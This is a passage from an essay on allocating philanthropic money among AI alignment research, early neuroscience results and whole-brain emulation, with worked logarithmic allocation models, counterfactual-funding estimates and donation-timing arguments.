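| 2027, if Congress replaces nothing | About $234 million |

The 2023 peak comes from The Transmitter, and the 2024 figure comes from an advocacy letter, *FY26 BRAIN Sign On Letter* (2025). The 2026 total comes from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), and is $108 million higher than the previous year's, according to the society's February newsletter. The last row excludes the $195 million that came from the Cures Act in 2026.

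The Transmitter reports that 150 supporting organisations asked Congress for $468 million for 2027 to fill the gap. They seem unlikely to get it. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion* that a House committee voted in June to raise the NIH's funding by 0.2 percent, after the president asked for a cut of $5.2 billion. An increase that small could replace the lost money only if the NIH took some from its other programmes.

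A shrinking public budget makes a private grant more valuable in one way, because the NIH is less likely to pay for the same work. But private projects depend on laboratories, equipment and trained staff that public money supports. If a laboratory loses its main grant, a donor who paid for an extra experiment there may get nothing.

Public funders can also set short deadlines. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) covers a new call for proposals that gave applicants about a month, which a former grant holder called "crazy". A laboratory that has already written a plan has a large advantage, so a small private grant for planning might bring in much more public money.

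Companies and charities already pay for a lot of scanning. Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus worked together for a decade on the male fly map. Google Research has also released a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish, and it is helping to map part of a mouse brain. A donor who wants more fish or mouse scans should therefore ask what Google plans to release next. Flourish is also buying microscopes, but as a start-up it has less reason to publish what it finds.

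A likely later funder lowers the value of a grant today because the grant then buys only an earlier result. Let R(now) be the chance that the work is ready before AGI if the donor pays today, R(later) the chance if someone else pays later, and p the probability that someone else would. The grant adds

R(now) − p × R(later).

If the same funder backs a project that needs six years, the project has a 56.5 percent chance of being ready in time. If there is a 60 percent chance that another funder would otherwise have started it three years later, giving it a 46 percent chance, then the grant adds 56.5 − 0.6 × 46, or about 29 percentage points. That is roughly half of what the first funder would have claimed by ignoring the other, so the real price per unit of progress is almost double what that claim would imply.

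The calculation leaves out what the other funder does with the money it saves. If a donor pays for work that the NIH would have supported, the NIH will most likely spend the savings on medicine or basic science that does little for AI safety. If the other funder is the Foresight Institute or the Amaranth Foundation, the savings probably go to another project with similar aims, so the donation loses much less of its value for AI safety.

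Grants can also attract money from other funders. If a $5 million pilot raised the chance that Congress pays for Marblestone and Payne's $150 million project from 5 to 10 percent, it would bring in $7.5 million on average. But the BRAIN Initiative is shrinking, so Congress might take the money from other brain research, and even a 5 percent chance may be optimistic.

The safest choice is work that nobody else has a reason to pay for. Medical funders have little interest in circuits with no link to a disease, nor do AI companies in carefully testing whether brain scans improve a model's moral judgement if ordinary answers would work as well. Faster tracing software is a less safe choice because Google and several universities are already competing to build it.

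### Whether neuroscientists would otherwise work on alignment

A grant also uses up people's time, and how much that matters depends on what they would have done without the grant. An expert in slicing and staining brains is very unlikely to have become an alignment researcher, but someone who trains neural networks to trace neurons might well have. Li and colleagues, for example, adapted language models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and that AI developers use routinely. Someone who can do this could start on many alignment experiments within weeks, though learning to choose good ones would take longer.

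Computational neuroscientists are somewhere between the two. They know how to find structure in the activity of thousands of cells, and interpretability researchers need similar methods, but they may have to learn how large language models work and how to write software at that scale. Moving from alignment to neuroscience is harder. An alignment researcher could soon help build models of neurons from existing data, but laboratory skills take far longer to learn.

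There is little evidence from actual careers. Schons trained as a doctor and worked for life-science start-ups before he took up emulation, and he and his colleagues then spent over 3,500 hours researching it. This suggests that an outsider can learn enough in a year or so to survey the field, though surveying is easier than running experiments. Dalrymple, by contrast, gave up work on uploading. The MATS training programme is evidence that people can enter alignment in fairly large numbers. These examples probably make changing fields look easier than it is, because they include only people who managed it, and those who tried and failed are much harder to find.

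Suppose a $10 million grant employs twenty people for three years, or 60 person-years, and an alignment researcher costs $100,000 a year but does work worth $300,000 a year to the funder. When she leaves for neuroscience, her old employer can spend her salary on something else, so the loss is $200,000 a year. If 5 percent of the 60 person-years would otherwise have gone to alignment, the grant costs an extra $600,000. If half would have, the extra cost is $6 million, and the project has to do 60 percent more good to be worth funding.

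A microscopy grant would probably be near the low end of that range, and a grant for machine learning on brain data near the high end. The main attraction of the quicker neuroscience projects is that they can produce results before AGI, because they need little laboratory work. But for the same reason, they tend to hire people whom alignment teams would also want, which partly offsets this advantage.

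Cuts to public funding affect these figures in two opposing ways. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that many neuroscientists were deeply anxious about the effects of the American cuts. A new grant is now more likely to employ someone who would otherwise have left research, so the same money adds more research. But some of those leaving have the skills for AI work, and a grant that keeps them in neuroscience could leave alignment with a few fewer recruits.

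A funder could instead pay for neuroscientists to move into alignment. A one-year fellowship placing ten of them in interpretability teams might cost $1.5 million. If three stayed in alignment for four more years and would never have entered it otherwise, the field would gain 12 person-years, worth $2.4 million at the same surplus of $200,000 per person-year. That would exceed the fellowship's cost even if the first year produced nothing. This estimate ignores the time of the researchers who train the newcomers, which may be scarcer than the money.

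## A worked budget under different assumptions

A funder has to judge timelines, the value of each field, other donors and hiring, and it is hard to guess how much a change in one of these should affect the grants. A small model helps, but all its inputs are invented, so the grants it produces matter less than how they change when an input does.

Suppose a funder has $50 million to add to three fields that already receive $240 million between them. In the logarithmic model, each doubling of a field's funding adds the same benefit. The table shows the size of that benefit in each timeline, on a scale where doubling alignment funding is worth 1.0 if AGI arrives within five years.

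| Field | Already receives | Short timelines | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream alignment | $200 million | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Early neuroscience results | $20 million | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Emulation | $20 million | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

### The allocation rule

Let w be a field's value averaged over the three timelines, with each timeline weighted by its probability, and let x be the field's total funding, including any grant. The funder wants to maximise the sum over the three fields of

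w × ln(x).

The derivative of w ln(x) is w/x, so that is what the next dollar achieves. If w/x is higher in alignment than in emulation, the funder gains by moving a dollar from emulation to alignment. Such moves stop helping once w/x is equal in every field that gets a grant, which means that total funding should be proportional to w:

x = T × w / W,

where T is all the money in the three fields ($290 million here) and W is the sum of their w's.

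If a field already has more than this share, the funder can't take money away from it, so the funder gives that field nothing and repeats the calculation with the remaining fields and their money.

Consider a funder who leans short, with probabilities of 50 percent for short timelines, 30 for medium and 20 for long. The values of w are

alignment: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.82

early results: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

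emulation: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.043

These add up to 0.923. Alignment's share of the $290 million is 290 × 0.82/0.923, or $257.6 million. Early results should have $18.9 million and emulation $13.5 million, but each already has $20 million, so all $50 million goes to alignment. As a check, the last million given to alignment adds 0.82/250 = 0.0033, while one more million would add 0.0030 in early results and 0.0022 in emulation.

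Emulation still has value to this funder, even though it receives no grant. Someone with the same views who controlled all $290 million would spend $13.5 million on it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes the related point that uncertainty about AI timelines matters even more for how people divide work among themselves than for what one person does.

A second funder leans long, with probabilities of 25, 30 and 45 percent. The values of w become 0.67 for alignment, 0.08 for early results and 0.093 for emulation, which add up to 0.843. The totals and grants are

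alignment: 290 × 0.67/0.843 = 230.5, a grant of $30.5 million

early results: 290 × 0.08/0.843 = 27.5, a grant of $7.5 million

emulation: 290 × 0.093/0.843 = 32.0, a grant of $12.0 million

If the probability of medium timelines stays at 30 percent, early results start to receive money when the probability of long timelines passes about 24 percent, and emulation does when it passes about 29 percent. Forecasts reasonably support a 10 to 30 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2045. Long timelines begin around 2041, so their probability should be slightly higher, but most of the resulting range is still too low for emulation to receive any money.

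The long-leaning funder's grant to emulation is also fragile. If emulation's value on long timelines is 0.10 instead of 0.20, its w falls to 0.048 and its share to $17.4 million. That is less than it already has, so it gets no grant. The other two fields then divide $270 million, including their existing funding. Alignment's total is 270 × 0.67/0.75 = $241.2 million, which requires a grant of $41.2 million. The total for early results is $28.8 million, which requires a grant of $8.8 million. Emulation needs a long-timeline value of at least 0.117 to receive a grant.

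### Which inputs each position disputes

The next table starts from the long-leaning funder and changes one judgement at a time. Grants are in millions of dollars.

| Claim | Changed input | Alignment | Early results | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| AGI will probably come soon | Probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Today's alignment work won't suit late AI | Alignment's long value is 0.1 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 18.1 |
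| Early results can do more to shape AI by about 2040 | Their medium value is 0.20 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Emulated people would add little | Emulation's long value is 0.02 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Emulation research does net harm | Emulation's value is negative | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0 |

People who fund emulation as insurance usually stress the probability of late AI, but they could make an equally good case from how quickly alignment work goes out of date. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that 1 to 30 percent of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That guess supports valuing alignment work under long timelines at nearer 0.1 than 0.4, though it covers only research on language models.

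Benson-Tilsen differs from these funders because he expects emulation research to do harm. He would give it nothing, even though his timelines are longer than those of anyone in the table.

Suppose the short-leaning funder sees a 10 percent chance of a moratorium that would push AGI beyond fifteen years. The probability of long timelines then rises from 20 to 28 percent, and only about $0.5 million moves from alignment, all of it to early results. With a 20 percent chance, which is high for a moratorium lasting more than a decade, early results get about $2.4 million and emulation $4.6 million.

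Putting extra weight on the mid-2030s changes the budget surprisingly little. Forethought gives two estimates of 2035's advantage over 2027, 29 percent and 54 percent. If the short-leaning funder raises every medium-timeline value by 29 percent, alignment still gets everything. Raising them by 54 percent moves less than $100,000 to early results, because alignment becomes more valuable in those years as well. Supporters of early neuroscience therefore have to show that their own projects would do unusually well on medium timelines.

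### Harm from faster AI, and the cost of people

To account for the risk of hastening AI, a funder can subtract a penalty c for each million dollars added to a field. The next million then achieves w/x − c, and the funder equalises this net value across fields. For the long-leaning funder, a penalty on emulation equal to a fifth of what its first extra million achieves cuts the grant from $12.0 million to about $4.8 million. A 40 percent penalty cuts it to zero. On the earlier figures, the harm could be seven times the benefit, far above that 40 percent.

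Alignment research can also speed up AI, so a funder who penalises only neuroscience for doing so biases the budget toward alignment. Under the same method, a penalty equal to a fifth of the value of alignment's first extra million dollars would reduce its grant from $30.5 million to $18.0 million and raise the other two grants.

Accounting for whom the grants employ moves money toward neuroscience, the opposite effect of a penalty on emulation. This scenario assumes that a fifth of what an alignment grant buys is work by people who would have done equally useful safety work anyway, so a dollar for alignment adds 80 cents of new work. It also assumes that neuroscience grants employ only people who would not otherwise work on safety. The long-leaning funder would then give alignment $20.2 million, early results $12.3 million and emulation $17.5 million. The short-leaning funder would move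 only $1.8 million, to early results. The assumption about neuroscience hires is much more plausible for microscopy than for projects that train AI models on brain recordings.

### What the model leaves out

Other donors' money stays fixed in the model, whatever happens. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, treats this more realistically by counting everything people will have spent on a problem before they need the solution. Late AI leaves more time for other donors to contribute, so today's dollar becomes a smaller part of the total. He compares work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of the first relative to the second is

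(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how relevant today's work would be) × (late total spending / early total spending).

With median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, this comes to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for later AI, although the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

The same correction sharply reduces funding for emulation. If AGI arrives late and each field has received three times as much money by then, the long-leaning funder should give about $47.3 million to alignment, $2.7 million to early results and nothing to emulation. The correction applies less to slow experiments, because later money can't speed them up.

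Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work later. Work for late AI then came out about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Emulation might benefit from this, since the field is so small that even a small grant can noticeably enlarge it. However, the guesses behind both results came from only five to eight people and varied widely.

New money could also reach alignment soon, which would help neuroscience. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) cites an estimate that donors could eventually spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and tries to work out how much of that would reach AI safety. If other donors doubled alignment's funding to $400 million, even the short-leaning funder would give $11.9 million to early results and $2.8 million to emulation.

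The model also treats the fields as independent, but some of the money for early results would also advance emulation, for example by making it cheaper to map a mouse's reward circuits. Alignment research, on the other hand, could make emulation less valuable. If it would make late AI safe in half of the long-timeline futures anyway, emulation matters mainly in the other half. Unless the value of 0.20 already accounts for this, it should be 0.10, and the emulation grant falls to zero.

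Assuming smooth returns is another simplification, because much of neuroscience needs a minimum outlay. Suppose that new money for emulation achieves nothing until it can pay for one complete project. The long-leaning funder should still pay for the project if it costs less than about $27 million, even though emulation would get only $12.0 million under smooth returns. If the project costs more, emulation should get nothing.

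Cook and Corlouer allow for something similar. In their model, spending builds up preparedness, R, and the chance that AGI goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))),

where R₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success and l sets how steeply the chance rises. The curve is S-shaped. Far below R₀, extra preparedness achieves little at first and then more and more. A funder with too little money to reach the steep part may do better to save or to join other donors.

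The most serious weakness is that the values are guesses. In the long-leaning case, the first extra dollar achieves about 1.4 times as much in emulation as in alignment. Earlier estimates put the return on further alignment spending at about 2.7 basis points per billion dollars, compared with 0.3 for emulation on the sceptics' figures and 1 in the more generous insurance example. To match those ratios, emulation's long-timeline value would have to fall from 0.20 to roughly 0.01 or 0.05, both well under the 0.117 it needs to receive a grant. The comparison is loose because the estimates assume different probabilities for late AI, but it suggests that 0.20 is very favourable to emulation.

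### When to spend the money

The example so far assumes that the funder spends everything at once. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) instead spreads a budget over the years before AI transforms the world, and assumes that the donor's money no longer matters after that. A donor certain that this would happen in five years would give 20 percent a year, and one certain of ten years would give 10 percent. A donor who thinks the two equally likely puts half the budget on each schedule, giving 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year. For a $50 million fund, that is $7.5 million a year followed by $2.5 million a year. Under the same method, a donor with a median timeline of seven years would give around 20 percent a year at first and less later. The method leaves out investment returns.

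Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI risk, earns interest on what is unspent, and buys research and influence over AI developers. They conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and up to 35 percent if AGI is likely by about 2030 and safety is hard. They estimate that funders actually spend at most 3 percent. They also find that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save money in case it comes late.

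The direction of this advice is more reliable than the percentages. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he gave some of them little more than five minutes' thought. A reader who checked part of the model found errors he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He also objected that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will respond.

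Better timeline forecasts would bring limited gains. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, finds that correcting someone who is nearly certain of the wrong timeline improves the result by about 20 to 40 percent, while changing someone's confidence by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing. The three-field model gives similar results. If the long-leaning funder is right but gives everything to alignment, the $50 million achieves 9 percent less than it could. If the short-leaning funder is right but uses the long-leaning split, it achieves 15 percent less.

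A recent dispute is about whether to save money for the period when AI can do the research. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss investment returns of 10 to 100 times and the case for spending most philanthropic money during that period. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might give 5 percent of its budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 percent instead.

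Carol N's main argument is that other donors own the same AI investments. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding, whereas $10 billion given later might be added to a trillion dollars a year from others. With logarithmic returns, the benefit falls from ln(2) to ln(1.01), a factor of about 70. The numbers are illustrative, and the article appeared on Manifund's blog and suggests Manifund as a recipient of faster giving. But the argument is sound if other donors' wealth grows as fast.

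Neuroscience fits both views better than one might expect from this disagreement. MacAskill also favours spending now on things that would let donors give more effectively later. Trained laboratory staff and finished animal experiments are good examples, as long as AGI doesn't arrive before anyone can use them.

### Paying in stages

A staged grant pays for a cheap test first, and for the larger project only if a specified event occurs. This is useful when a single uncertain input, such as the value of emulation if timelines are long, determines whether a field gets any funding.

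The long-leaning funder values emulation at 0.10 and would therefore give it nothing. Suppose that figure is an average, with a 25 percent chance that the true value is 0.34 and a 75 percent chance that it is 0.02. A $2 million study could test whether models built from scans of dead zebrafish can predict activity that researchers recorded in the same fish while they were alive. For simplicity, assume the study reveals the true value and achieves nothing else.

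After success, emulation's w is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.34 = 0.156. The three fields have $288 million between them after the cost of the test, and emulation's share is 288 × 0.156/0.906, or $49.6 million. After failure, the remaining $48 million goes to the other two fields. Alignment gets at least $13.0 million and early results at least $5.4 million in both cases, so the funder can pay those amounts immediately:

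| $ million | Paid now | Added after success | Added after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2.0 | – | – |
| Alignment | 13.0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| Early results | 5.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Emulation | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

On average, this plan achieves 5 percent more than splitting the $50 million without a test. The test would be worth up to about $4.7 million.

Those figures don't include the loss from waiting. If the funder's 25 percent probability of short timelines is spread evenly over five years, each year of delay adds a 5 percent chance that AGI arrives before the reserve can do any good. Most of the reserve will probably go to alignment in the end, so a delay of about 21 months would cancel the whole gain from the test. A study of existing zebrafish data might finish in time, but a new mouse experiment probably wouldn't. A funder who gets a fresh budget every year can avoid the problem by spending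 this year's money now and using the test result to allocate next year's.

The event has to be specific enough that people who want the money can't argue about whether it has happened. A good criterion for a fly or mouse emulation would require it to predict recordings its builders had not seen, including the effects of silencing particular neurons, and to learn from experience as the animal does. Lifelike movement would be too weak a criterion. An independent laboratory should run the test. Success would raise emulation's value on long timelines, but it would show much less about whether an emulated person would be trustworthy.

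Cheaper scanning should attract more money only if it brings useful results sooner or makes a complete project affordable. If prices halve for everything a field buys, its benefit rises from w ln(x) to w ln(2x), which equals w ln(x) plus a constant, so the next dollar achieves exactly what it did before. The condition for adding money could be that an independent group maps a cubic millimetre of mouse brain at a stated price per neuron, including all checking.

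Of the triggers, a binding halt to AI development would change the budget most. If a halt changed the probabilities to 5, 15 and 80 percent, alignment would already have more than its share, so the whole $50 million would go to neuroscience, with $13.6 million for early results and $36.4 million for emulation. But a halt would also make alignment research more useful. If it raised alignment's long-timeline value from 0.4 to 0.8, alignment would get $20.0 million, early results $6.1 million and emulation $23.9 million.

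Voluntary accords and pauses of a few weeks shouldn't count as a halt. The condition could require a law or treaty that the leading AI countries enforce and that seems likely to last long enough for the research to finish. Every condition also needs an expiry date. If the event hasn't happened by then, any money still in reserve goes to the best available use.
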